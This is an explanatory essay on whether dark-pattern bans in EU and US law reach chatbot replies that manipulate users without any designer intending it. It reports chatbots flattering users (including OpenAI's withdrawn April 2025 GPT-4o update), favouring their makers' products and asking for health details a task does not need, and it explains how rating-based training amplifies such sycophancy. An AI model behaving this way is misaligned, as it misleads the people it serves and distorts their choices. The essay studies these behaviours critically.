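# Dark-pattern bans and manipulative chatbot replies that no designer intended

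## What dark patterns are and which laws ban them

A dark pattern is an interface that deceives or manipulates people, or otherwise impairs their ability to choose freely. Some writers prefer the term "deceptive design". An airline's booking page that adds travel insurance to the basket without asking is a dark pattern, and so is a mailing list that makes subscribers log in with a password they forgot long ago before they can unsubscribe. Consumer law in the European Union and the United States now bans many such designs, either by name or under much older rules against unfair trading.

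Chatbots raise the question of whether a ban on dark patterns covers unintended manipulative replies, which the drafters of these bans mostly did not face. A chatbot generates new text for each user. Some of its replies flatter the user, steer a purchase or pry into private matters, and training can produce such replies even though nobody at the company chose or instructed them.

Lawmakers wrote dark-pattern bans with deliberately designed screens in mind. A designer placed a button, a manager approved it, and every visitor saw more or less the same thing. An inspector could take a screenshot and ask who had decided on the layout. There may be no such decision behind a chatbot's reply. Two users who ask the same question may get different answers, and it is not obvious that a sentence in a conversation is part of an interface at all. How much this matters depends on each law's wording, especially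 on whether a court has to ask what the company meant (an intent test) or what the practice does, or is likely to do, to people's decisions (an effect test).

### Where the term came from

The user-experience designer Harry Brignull proposed the name in a blog post, *Dark Patterns* (8 July 2010), while collecting examples for a conference talk. Designers already used the word "antipattern" for bad design that comes from laziness or mistakes. Brignull wanted another word for designs "crafted with great attention to detail" by people who use their understanding of human psychology to trick users. The first list included the airline insurance, the unsubscribe login, services that asked for a user's email password to find friends and then sent out messages in the user's name, and even supermarkets that packed items in different-sized bundles so that shoppers could not compare prices. Brignull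 left out plain scams and wanted tricks used by otherwise honest companies.

Intention was therefore part of the idea from the start. A dark pattern differed from a clumsy design because somebody had crafted it deliberately, so by that definition an accidental dark pattern is almost a contradiction in terms.

The simplest of three examples that recur in the literature is the pre-ticked box, where a company selects the option it prefers and leaves the user to notice and undo it. *Dark commercial patterns* (2022), a report for consumer authorities by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, attributes the effect of such designs to default bias, people's tendency to stay with whatever is already set. The report's review of the evidence suggests that pre-ticking may work at least as well as nagging or manipulating people's emotions, even though it looks mild.

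A hidden cancel button works by wearing people down. *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022), which presents a dataset of dark patterns from shopping sites, shows a page with a button for adding a membership to the cart but none for cancelling it. The company openly tells members that they have to phone or email to cancel, but this makes leaving more tiresome than joining.

*A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) gives the example of a countdown timer that falsely presents a purchase as urgent, when the offer actually continues after the clock reaches zero. EU law banned this kind of false claim years before Brignull's post. The 2005 *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* blacklists practices that count as unfair in all circumstances, including falsely claiming that a product will be available only for a very limited time.

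So a dark pattern need not contain a falsehood. The OECD makes the same point about confirmshaming, which means wording the "no" option to make the user feel guilty for choosing it: the pressure is in plain view, and a ban on deception may not cover it. Flattery from a chatbot can be similar, since it may work even when the user can see that it is praise.

The design in all three examples also stays fixed, so anyone can load the page, look for the cancel button, or wait for the timer to run out and reload. This makes an investigator's work much easier in practice, but much of that advantage is lost with a chatbot.

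Even before chatbots arrived, though, dark patterns could arise without a designer who intended to manipulate anyone. Online businesses run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a page to randomly selected groups of customers and keep whichever version earns more. According to the OECD, an American ticket reseller found in 2015 that customers spent over 20 per cent more when the site didn't show mandatory fees until the end of the purchase. It went back to hiding the fees to remain competitive. In that case, someone at the company saw the result and made the decision. But the OECD warned in 2022 that when software runs the experiments and adjusts the page by itself, there may be no human designer actively putting the dark pattern in place. Even human designers, it added, may bear no malice or fail to notice what they have built. Chatbots extend the problem from page design to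 the wording of replies.

### Purpose and effect in the definitions

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of dark patterns, and for chatbots the most important disagreement is over whether a dark pattern has to be intentional. *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns* (2024) describes dark patterns as "intentionally crafted designs" that induce users to take actions they might refuse if fully informed. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) describes them as design choices that subvert, impair or distort a user's ability to make autonomous and informed choices, "regardless of the designer's intent".

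The first word of the earlier definition excludes an unintended manipulative reply. Such a reply can meet the definition from Gray and colleagues if it has the required effect and counts as a design choice. The second condition is open to dispute because nobody chose the wording of the reply, although the company did choose to train and release the model.

Academics and regulators had been cataloguing the same tricks under different names, so Gray and colleagues merged ten taxonomies into a single list of 64 types. They also observed that legislators had by then banned dark patterns in general terms, but neither enforcement actions nor court rulings had established which specific practices were illegal. Whether a chatbot reply is illegal also has to be decided from that general wording.

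The OECD's working definition of dark patterns is based mainly on their effect. It covers business practices that use elements of digital choice architecture (the way a site or app arranges and presents options) and undermine consumers' autonomy, decision-making or choice. The OECD argues that requiring intent would miss designs that came about without malice, requiring deception would leave out confirmshaming and nagging, and requiring harm would exclude some widely recognised dark patterns because their harm is often difficult or impossible to measure. The definition therefore describes dark patterns as often deceptive and likely to cause harm, but does not require proof of either in every case. It is meant to help regulators discuss dark patterns and is not legally binding.

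Legislators began using the term at about the same time. California's Privacy Rights Act of 2020 was, as far as the OECD could establish, the first statute to define it, as a user interface "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect" of subverting or impairing the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The definition refers both to design, which suggests a designer, and to the interface's effect. In 2022 the state's privacy regulator proposed rules under which a practice could count as a dark pattern regardless of what the business intended.

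The EU adopted its Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online intermediaries, in the same year. According to *Recital 67* of the act, dark patterns are practices that materially distort or impair people's ability to make autonomous and informed choices, "either on purpose or in effect". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not themselves rules that a company can break.

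Jakubek (2026) points out in *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture* that every way of laying out options steers people to some degree. Advice does too. A chatbot that answers the question "which of these phones should I buy?" influences the purchase, and the user asked it to. A legislator who bans designs by their effect, without requiring intent, therefore needs another way to separate acceptable influence from the prohibited kind, and relies mostly on words such as "materially" and "substantial".

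Brignull notes in *Chapter 1. A primer on design industry terminology* that "deceptive" has a narrow technical meaning in US federal law, so American lawyers use the phrase "deceptive pattern" with caution. EU law now defines "dark pattern", and the term will probably stay in use there whichever term designers come to prefer.

### The laws, their enforcers and their penalties

Four EU laws and two layers of American law are relevant here. An EU regulation applies directly, in the same words, in every member state, while a directive sets a result that each state must write into its own law. The DSA is a regulation, and the law firm DLA Piper (2024) describes it as directly applicable throughout the EU and across all sectors. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act, whose Article 5 prohibits a short list of AI practices, are also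 regulations. The UCPD is a directive. Member states had to adopt matching laws by June 2007 and apply them from that December, so a French court hearing a case about a false countdown applies French consumer law. The UCPD is still in force, though the European Commission includes it in a review of consumer law on digital fairness. Jakubek notes that the Commission wants a Digital Fairness Act, which is not yet law, to fill gaps in the existing rules.

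In civil enforcement, a public authority acts against a company to stop a practice or impose a fine, while in a private lawsuit, a person harmed by the practice sues for a remedy such as compensation. The UCPD provides for both. Authorities or courts can prohibit a practice, and consumers can seek damages, a price reduction or the end of the contract. *DSA decoded #1* (2024), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that private actions also run alongside public enforcement of the DSA. In the United States, only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring a case under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Consumers who want to sue usually turn to state law.

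| Law | Who must comply | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25 | Providers of online platforms | The European Commission for very large platforms; national authorities for the rest | 6% of annual worldwide turnover |
| UCPD | Traders dealing with consumers | National consumer authorities and courts | Set nationally; in coordinated cross-border cases the ceiling must be at least 4% of turnover in the states concerned |
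| GDPR | Organisations that decide how to use personal data, and those that process it for them | National data protection authorities | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Providers, who make AI systems available, and deployers, who use them in their business | National market surveillance authorities; for some systems the Commission's AI Office | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
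| FTC Act, Section 5 | Most businesses, with exceptions such as banks | The FTC | Usually no fine for a first breach; about $53,000 per violation of an FTC order or rule |
| US state law | Varies; generally businesses that deal with the state's residents | State attorneys general, and under many statutes consumers themselves | Varies; under California's privacy law about $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |

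Under the DSA, an online platform is a hosting service that stores users' information and makes it public at their request, such as a social network or marketplace. The European Commission is the main regulator of platforms that reach at least 45 million users in the EU, and other platforms answer to the member state where they are established. Chapter 4 of the DSA requires member states to set the same 6 per cent ceiling on fines for the companies they supervise.

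In proceedings against a very large platform, the Commission can request information, open an investigation, issue a preliminary finding of a breach and then adopt a final decision, with a fine and an order to change the practice (Peers, 2026). A company can avoid the fine by offering binding commitments before the final decision, which amounts to a settlement.

Intent can matter for penalties even where the ban itself does not mention it. Under Article 74 of the European Union's DSA, the Commission may fine a very large platform for a breach committed "intentionally or negligently". Under the UCPD, an authority or court can order a trader to stop a practice without proof that the trader acted intentionally or negligently, or that any consumer lost money. A company could therefore have to change a chatbot's behaviour even where a fine would be harder to justify.

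The American penalties apply to each violation, so they can add up even though each is tiny beside a share of worldwide turnover. Ten thousand violations at $53,000 each would, in theory, come to $530 million. A company may also have to pay after a first breach of Section 5, even though that breach carries no fine. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million for refunds to settle FTC charges over designs that led players into unwanted purchases. Gray and colleagues list that case among the early actions against dark patterns, along with settlements between several US states and Google over the collection of location data.

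These laws overlap, and Jakubek calls the EU's part of the framework fragmented. The fragmentation comes partly from the DSA, whose Article 25 ban does not apply to practices that the UCPD or the GDPR already covers. An online marketplace that hides its cancel button from paying members may therefore have to answer to a national consumer authority under the UCPD rather than to the Commission under the DSA, even though almost anyone would call the design a dark pattern.

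## How training produces manipulative replies that nobody chose

A lawyer can try every dark-pattern ban on the same three invented chatbot replies, none of which anybody at the company chose.

| | The user asks | The chatbot's reply | The order in the control version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | Whether to put savings into a business plan. The plan is weak: the product costs more to make than customers will pay. | It praises the plan and encourages the user to start. The user does, and loses €8,000. | "Praise every business idea." |
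| Reply B | Which bookkeeping app to buy. | It recommends the provider's own app over better ones. There is no advertising deal. | "Always recommend our own app." |
| Reply C | For help drafting a cover letter. | It asks about illnesses and medication, which the letter does not need. | "Collect health details whenever you can." |

In the control version of each reply, the chatbot sends the user the same words, but because the system prompt tells it to. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, which users normally don't see. Someone wrote the instruction to send the reply, just as someone designs a hidden cancel button, and an investigator who obtains the system prompt can read it. The original versions had no such instruction. If a ban covers a control but not the matching original, the ban depends in some way on intent, even if it never uses the word.

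### From human ratings to a model's habits

A language model first learns from an enormous body of writing to predict which words come next. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's opinions of the model's replies to shape its later ones.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual training procedure before proposing a shortcut. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives a reply a higher score the more likely raters would be to choose it. They then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the way it wrote before. Raters only choose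 between replies, and nobody writes a flattering sentence or asks for one.

To turn raters' choices into numerical rewards, developers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the share of raters who choose one reply over another depends only on the gap between the two replies' rewards. If a share p of raters chooses the first reply, the gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. An even split gives a gap of zero. If raters prefer an agreeable reply to a critical one 55 per cent of the time, the gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

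That is a small gap, but training can magnify it. The model that strikes the best possible balance between earning reward and staying close to its earlier behaviour follows this rule:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the prompt, meaning all the text the model is given before it replies, and y is one possible reply. π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model, the version from before this stage, gives that reply. π*(y|x) is the same probability after tuning, and r(x,y) is the reply's reward. β (beta) is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a smaller β lets tuning change the model more to increase reward. The exponential function is exp, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The values are scaled so that the probabilities of all possible replies to a prompt add up to one.

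Suppose the model can give the user with the business plan only two replies, one that praises the plan and one that points out the flaw, and that the reference model gives each of them half the time. Dividing the gap of 0.20 by β = 0.1 gives 2.0, and exp(2.0) is about 7.4. Praise becomes about 7.4 times as likely as criticism, which changes the 50/50 split to about 88/12.

The value of β determines how much training amplifies a mild preference among raters. At β = 1, the tuned model would reproduce the raters' 55/45 split, and at β = 0.05 it would praise the plan about 98 per cent of the time. Engineers choose β for other reasons. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the model within the range where the reward model's scores are accurate and prevents it from collapsing into a few high-scoring replies.

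The shift also depends on how often the reference model praised the plan to begin with. If it did so only one time in ten, the same gap would raise praise to about 45 per cent. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally that the shift almost disappears where the reference model already gives one kind of answer nearly every time. Training should therefore shift answers less on simple arithmetic than on the merits of a business idea, where the model could plausibly go either way.

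The 88/12 figure illustrates an ideal case and is not a forecast for any product. Real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and real training only approximates the optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that both could change the size of the effect.

### What raters reward

The 55 per cent in the example is close to what researchers have measured, if ties are split evenly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of human choices between chatbot replies and used an AI grader to score how far each reply agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, a collection of crowdworkers' choices from the AI company Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5 per cent of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent. The two replies were equally agreeable in the other 39.6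 per cent, and splitting those ties evenly gives about 55 per cent. The same calculation gives 54 per cent for Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on models' replies, and 51 per cent for Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries.

Agreement is often the right response because the user's claim is correct, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the lean toward agreement was often largest in those cases. On invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more validating reply more often than the less validating one, by 23.4 percentage points, but in Community Alignment the less validating reply led by 2.3 points. The researchers conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because people generally like agreement. Raters could still teach flattery indirectly, because if most users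 in a dataset happen to be right, a model can learn that agreement is generally rewarded and then agree with users who are wrong.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports similarly mixed results from the same Anthropic data. It analyzes which of 23 features of a reply best predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors, but people also tended to choose truthful replies.

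Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the replies that endorsed the error scored higher on average. The team then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more candidates increased sycophancy on the questions where endorsing the error had scored higher, and reduced it on the rest. The damage from this optimisation is therefore easy to miss in an average across all the questions.

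Developers sometimes replace human raters with an AI judge that follows written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant criteria could have a similar side effect. They trained a small Meta model, Llama 3.2 3B, with criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and compared it with versions trained on criteria that suppressed the same values. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the emphasised values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it; values picked at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. Still, it is a clear example of how manipulative replies can arise without anyone intending them. A developer who writes "be supportive" into the criteria may also get a model that is somewhat more likely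 to praise bad business plans.

Even a perfect record of what people like would not show what does them good. The user who gets Reply A feels encouraged by the praise and perhaps presses the thumbs-up button. The user loses the €8,000 months later, so the training data contain any thumbs-up but not the loss. A rater hired to compare replies also finishes the job before anyone learns whether the business survives.

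People also seem to be poor judges of flattery while they are receiving it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which users rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted sycophantic models more, considered them less biased and were more willing to use them again. A thumbs-up button collects ratings from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings are especially worrying, because someone who shares the mistake in a question may prefer a reply that repeats it.

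### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train an update of its GPT-4o model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It explained what had happened internally in a longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May).

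During training, OpenAI scores replies on several criteria, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight given to each of these signals shapes the finished model. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new signal from users' ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies.

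Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover it, and none of the tests used to decide on a release tracked it. OpenAI relied on the positive test results over the expert testers' impressions and released the update, which it later described as "the wrong call".

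The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

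The episode is the closest publicly documented case to Reply A, though it lacks Reply A's control. OpenAI's written guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so the company had in effect instructed the model not to do this. The behaviour still resulted from people's decisions to add the ratings, set the weights and release the model despite their testers' doubts. Whether any of those choices amounts to intent is a legal question. The A/B test was much like the ticket reseller's test of hidden fees, because in both cases customers' immediate reactions favoured the version that served them worse. But OpenAI's managers, unlike the reseller's, could not see the drawback in the results they had.

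All of this comes from OpenAI, and neither post gives a figure for how much more often the updated model flattered people. OpenAI's explanation of the causes is also an early assessment, made within a week of the withdrawal.

The second post also mentions ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations as a possible factor. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that this happened broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found stronger evidence. They wrote 3,298 messages to draw out inappropriate agreement and sent them to 14 models, with and without background about the user. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised the rate, even when the personality was someone else's, while a long stretch of neutral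 analytical text lowered it slightly. An operator can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic by switching on a memory feature, without further training or any instruction to flatter.

### Recommendations that tilt without an advertising deal

Reply B can instead originate in the text a model learns from before any rater sees its replies. That text mentions some companies constantly and others hardly at all, and it includes reviews, endorsements and complaints about them. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports experiments on how this affects product recommendations. When two products were identical except for brand, the models almost always recommended the favoured brand. As soon as the products differed in quality, the brand preference vanished and the products' features explained 82 per cent of the variation in the recommendations.

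This finding makes Reply B harder to explain. Better bookkeeping apps exist, so a model given all the features and prices should recommend one of them. A bias from the original training text would matter mainly when the model lacks that information, for example when the user asks for a good app and the model answers from what it learned in training. Such a bias would also favour famous names, so a start-up's chatbot might well recommend the start-up's larger competitors.

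Fine-tuning can more directly lead a model to favour its provider's product. Developers naturally include examples that teach the model who made it and how the company's products work. The model may then have detailed, favourable information about the provider's app and only vague information about its rivals. That could be enough to produce Reply B, even though every example was accurate and nobody asked for favouritism.

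Ratings may also push models towards enthusiastic recommendations, because these are pleasant to read. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the US civil-liberties organisation the Center for Democracy & Technology, cites research in which feedback training encouraged models to recommend products even when they had access to negative or uncertain information about those products. That would explain why a chatbot warmly recommends a mediocre app, but not why it recommends its provider's app in particular.

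These causes are almost impossible to tell apart from the outside. Joshi and colleagues note that ChatGPT users can't tell whether a product suggestion reflects their own history, general search results, an affiliate relationship or commercial incentives in the model's training. Users also can't distinguish Reply B from its control, in which the same recommendation came from an instruction in the system prompt.

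### Questions that the task does not need

A chatbot often has good reason to ask a question. When Joshi and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude about furniture for a particular design style, both asked about the room's layout and dimensions, the existing furniture and the budget. The researchers class this as a form of "privacy Zuckering", a designers' term for getting people to share more than they intended, but they accept that such questions can be helpful.

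If raters even slightly prefer replies that ask for details, the formula applies to questions as it does to praise. The model could learn a general habit of asking, and a simple preference for tailored replies would not teach it to avoid questions about health. In Reply C, such a question is even plausibly relevant, because applicants sometimes have to explain a gap in their employment and illness is a common reason for one. This account is an inference from how the training works, since the experiments on rater preferences described above measured agreement and did not look at questions.

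There is evidence that chatbots pry. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 482 incidents from two public databases of AI failures and found enough cases of assistants suddenly asking about names, relationships or mental health to give them a separate category, "unprompted intimacy probing". In a milder example from Joshi and colleagues, ChatGPT answered general questions about lab results and then invited the user to share the report, while advising against including a name or ID number. That conversation was already about health, unlike one about a cover letter.

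The company may benefit from the answers even if it never intended the chatbot to ask the question. Joshi and colleagues point out that AI companies have an interest in gathering user data, and that a chatbot built to prolong conversations will collect more of it. The answers may also end up in the kind of user profile that made models more sycophantic in the Meta experiments, so prying questions could lead to more flattery in later conversations.

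### How common such replies are

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to count manipulative replies. The researchers gave 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour. Three AI judges assessed the 9,240 replies and found the targeted behaviour in 48 per cent of them on average, with individual models ranging from 30 to 61 per cent. The rate was 29 per cent for brand bias (favouring the model's maker or its products) and 13 per cent for sycophancy. None of the six categories covered needless personal questions.

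These rates are out of date, as companies have long since replaced the models. Even at the time they did not describe everyday use, because the prompts were designed to elicit bad behaviour and the test left out the private system prompts that companies add in their products. The 48 per cent average also covers much that has little to do with consumer choice, such as producing harmful content. Each score applies to only one version of a model, so GPT-4o's 16 per cent rate for sycophancy may not hold for the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew.

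The differences between companies may be less outdated than the rates. GPT-4 showed brand bias in 64 per cent of the relevant tests and Mistral 7B, a small model from the French company Mistral, in 1 per cent. Models from the same developer tended to resemble each other, which Kran and colleagues attribute to shared data and training methods, and perhaps to the developer's values. In their summary, they go further and describe some models as "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products". The experiment cannot support that claim because it measured only the replies, and a rate of 64 per cent could result either from a deliberate decision to favour the company's products or from an unintended effect of the training data.

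In a report published in May 2026, Joshi and colleagues draw on a large literature review to list 37 dark patterns that could occur in chatbots. They illustrate the list with cases from the press and their own conversations with current products. They give no rates and warn that the same prompt may produce a different reply another time, so the report is better evidence of what can happen than of how often. They argue that chatbots can produce dark patterns that no designer intended, but that the patterns differ from platform to platform, which suggests that design choices often create the conditions for them.

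Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 and showed each of them 11 pairs of chatbot replies, without saying that one reply in each pair was manipulative and the other neutral. Of the 34, 31 recognised brand favouritism, but only 17 recognised excessive flattery. In the brand favouritism scenario, however, the user had only asked which colour of light helps with sleep, and the chatbot added a list of products with prices. Reply B answers a request for a recommendation, so fewer people would probably notice its bias.

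Of the 25 participants counted as recognising flattery in a later part of the analysis, eight still preferred the flattering reply, and a thumbs-up from any of them would have counted as much as anyone else's. The paper doesn't explain why this count is 25 when an earlier one was 17. Its overall figures are also inconsistent. Participants recognised 310 of 374 manipulative replies, or 83 per cent, but the average person recognised about 7.5 of 11, or 68 per cent. Interviewers explained the pattern to people who had missed it, so the higher counts may include some who saw it only afterwards. The sample was small and young and the dialogues were prepared, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference between an obvious sales pitch and a compliment.

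The interviewers also asked who was responsible. When a chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor, 22 participants named the company, eight the model and two the user, while two blamed nobody. When a chatbot gave academic references that appeared to be invented, 13 named the model and 11 the company. Six people held the user responsible for falling for excessive flattery. Some participants suspected that the company had made its model behave this way on purpose, and one thought the cause might just be a technical issue.

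## Intent, and manipulation without a manipulator

A company that orders its chatbot to flatter people is more to blame than one that had no way of knowing about the flattery, and many companies fall somewhere in between. Criminal law has the most precise terms for these degrees of blame, and consumer law uses some of them, for example when it reserves fines for companies that acted intentionally or negligently.

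The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American state legislatures, distinguishes four mental states: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, a teaching text, ranks them in that order from most to least culpable. A company may have none of these mental states if it neither knew about a problem nor had reason to suspect one.

| State of mind | The company's attitude to the manipulative reply | Example |
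|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It wants users to receive such replies | The system prompt contains the order "Praise every business idea" |
| Knowledge | It is practically certain that users will receive them | Tests reveal the flattery, and the company leaves it in place |
| Conscious risk-taking (recklessness) | It knows of a serious and unjustified risk and goes ahead | Staff warn that training on thumbs-up ratings may cause flattery, and the company uses them anyway |
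| Carelessness (negligence) | It is unaware of the risk, but a reasonable company would have noticed | The company trains on the same ratings and never tests for flattery |
| Blameless ignorance | It is unaware, and reasonable tests would not have revealed the problem | Flattery appears only after an unusual series of messages that no tester tried |

The choice of a training metric is hard to classify by intent because developers make it deliberately, but usually for a purpose other than manipulation. Engineers who reward thumbs-up ratings, for example, want satisfied users. Whether they are reckless or careless about flattery depends on what they knew, or should have known, about such ratings. After several years of published research on sycophancy, a developer could hardly call Reply A, the praise for a bad business plan, a complete surprise. Reply C, the question about illnesses during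 work on a cover letter, is easier to excuse because researchers have paid much less attention to needless questions. OpenAI's release of the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts probably falls between conscious risk-taking and carelessness.

The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2*, a proposal for Washington's criminal law, defines knowledge as awareness that one's conduct is practically certain to cause a result. A small risk in each conversation becomes a near-certainty across a large service. If a chatbot gives a manipulative reply in one conversation in a thousand, the probability that 10,000 separate conversations include no such reply is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A company that has measured this rate and keeps the service running knows that some users will get such replies, though it can't say which. A court that looked only at the one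 user who complained might still call this recklessness, because the risk to that user was small.

### The service, the reply and the effect

A company can admit that it chose to build a chatbot, train it on people's ratings, release it and charge for it, yet deny that it intended a particular reply. Intending to run a service is different from intending what the service tells a particular user, just as an airline intends to run its flights but doesn't intend the delays.

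The control versions complicate this contrast. Someone did write "Always recommend our own app", but that person chose only the kind of reply, left the wording to the model, and never saw the user's question or the answer. Ordinary dark patterns are similar, since the designer of a hidden cancel button never meets the customers who fail to find it. The fact that nobody chose a particular sentence therefore can't be a defence by itself, because it would excuse the controls as well.

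Someone can also intend a reply without intending to manipulate. Whoever wrote "Collect health details whenever you can" may have believed that fuller answers make better cover letters. That person intended the chatbot to ask, but may not have intended to trick or pressure anyone into answering. If a law punishes only an intent to mislead, a regulator has to prove that intent as well. Under a law on how companies treat their customers, proving that the company deliberately ran the service may be enough.

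### The argument from missing intent

A company defending one of the three original replies could argue as follows:

1. Manipulation requires an intention to manipulate.
2. The model has no intention that the law recognises.
3. No human at the company formed such an intention.
4. Therefore nobody manipulated the user, and a ban on manipulation does not apply.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a regulator has to reject at least one premise or do without the concept of manipulation. Many bans allow the second option because they also cover designs that deceive people or otherwise impair their choices. The argument matters most in cases that depend on the word "manipulate".

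### Whether manipulation requires intent

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). Several of the definitions it quotes include intent. Jason Hanna says manipulation involves intentionally using non-rational influences that make the target's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo describes it as intentionally exploiting people's ability to act on reasons in order to undermine their efforts to do so. He thinks this is wrong because the manipulator turns someone's own capacity to decide against them to serve the manipulator's ends.

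Everyday cases support these definitions. A friend who sincerely overrates your business plan gives you bad advice, and you may lose as much money as the user who received Reply A, but few people would say the friend manipulated you. If the friend's aim were instead to get a commission from your supplier, most people would call it manipulation, even though the words and the loss were the same.

Other philosophers think manipulation doesn't require a full intention to mislead. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim to get someone to do what one wants while being reckless about the means, and that manipulators need not be aware of this aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty, and in Manne's telling that seems to be the point of the gifts, although Joan never consciously intends it. These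 examples weaken the first premise but don't refute it for chatbots, because Baron's reckless persuader and Joan both have minds and aims of some kind.

The philosopher Michael Klenk (2021) goes further in *(Online) Manipulation*. On his definition, I manipulate you if I aim to make you do, think or feel something without caring whether my method shows you any reasons you have for doing so. A car dealer who appeals to a buyer's pride because pride sells cars is a manipulator. So is a father who makes his daughter feel guilty until she cancels a trip, even though she can see what he is doing. Klenk uses such cases to reject the popular view that manipulation is always hidden.

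This definition still requires an aim, and it isn't obvious who has one when a chatbot replies. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, later replaced the manipulator's intention with the function of the influence. A page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of keeping customers locked in if that effect explains why the page has this design, whatever any designer had in mind. Klenk also changed "careless" to "indifferent", because a skilled manipulator may plan the influence very carefully. Influence is indifferent in this sense if a wish to show people their reasons doesn't explain the choice of method.

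The revised account gives different results for the three replies:

- The praise in Reply A probably counts. Training favoured praise because raters liked it, and the same training would have favoured it whether or not the plan was any good. The function, however, was to please the user. Nobody, and nothing in the training, aimed at the €8,000 investment that followed.
- Reply B, the recommendation of the provider's own bookkeeping app, may not count. If the model simply learned more about that app than about its rivals, the tilt is a by-product with no function. It would acquire one if the company compared several versions and kept this one because it sold more subscriptions.
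- Reply C depends on why the model learned to ask questions. If raters rewarded questions because they made a reply seem attentive, the question about illnesses is there to please, and its relevance to the letter had little to do with it.

The obvious objection is that this definition covers too much. Klenk counts a politician as a manipulator if they give voters sound arguments only because such arguments win votes. RLHF also selects accurate replies partly because raters like them, so a correct and useful answer might count as manipulation too. Klenk replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, but a regulator then needs another test to decide which manipulation to ban. Developers can also point out that they score replies for accuracy as well as popularity, so the aim of giving people good reasons partly explains what a chatbot writes. Klenk himself calls the risk of classifying too much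 generative AI as manipulative a key challenge for the account.

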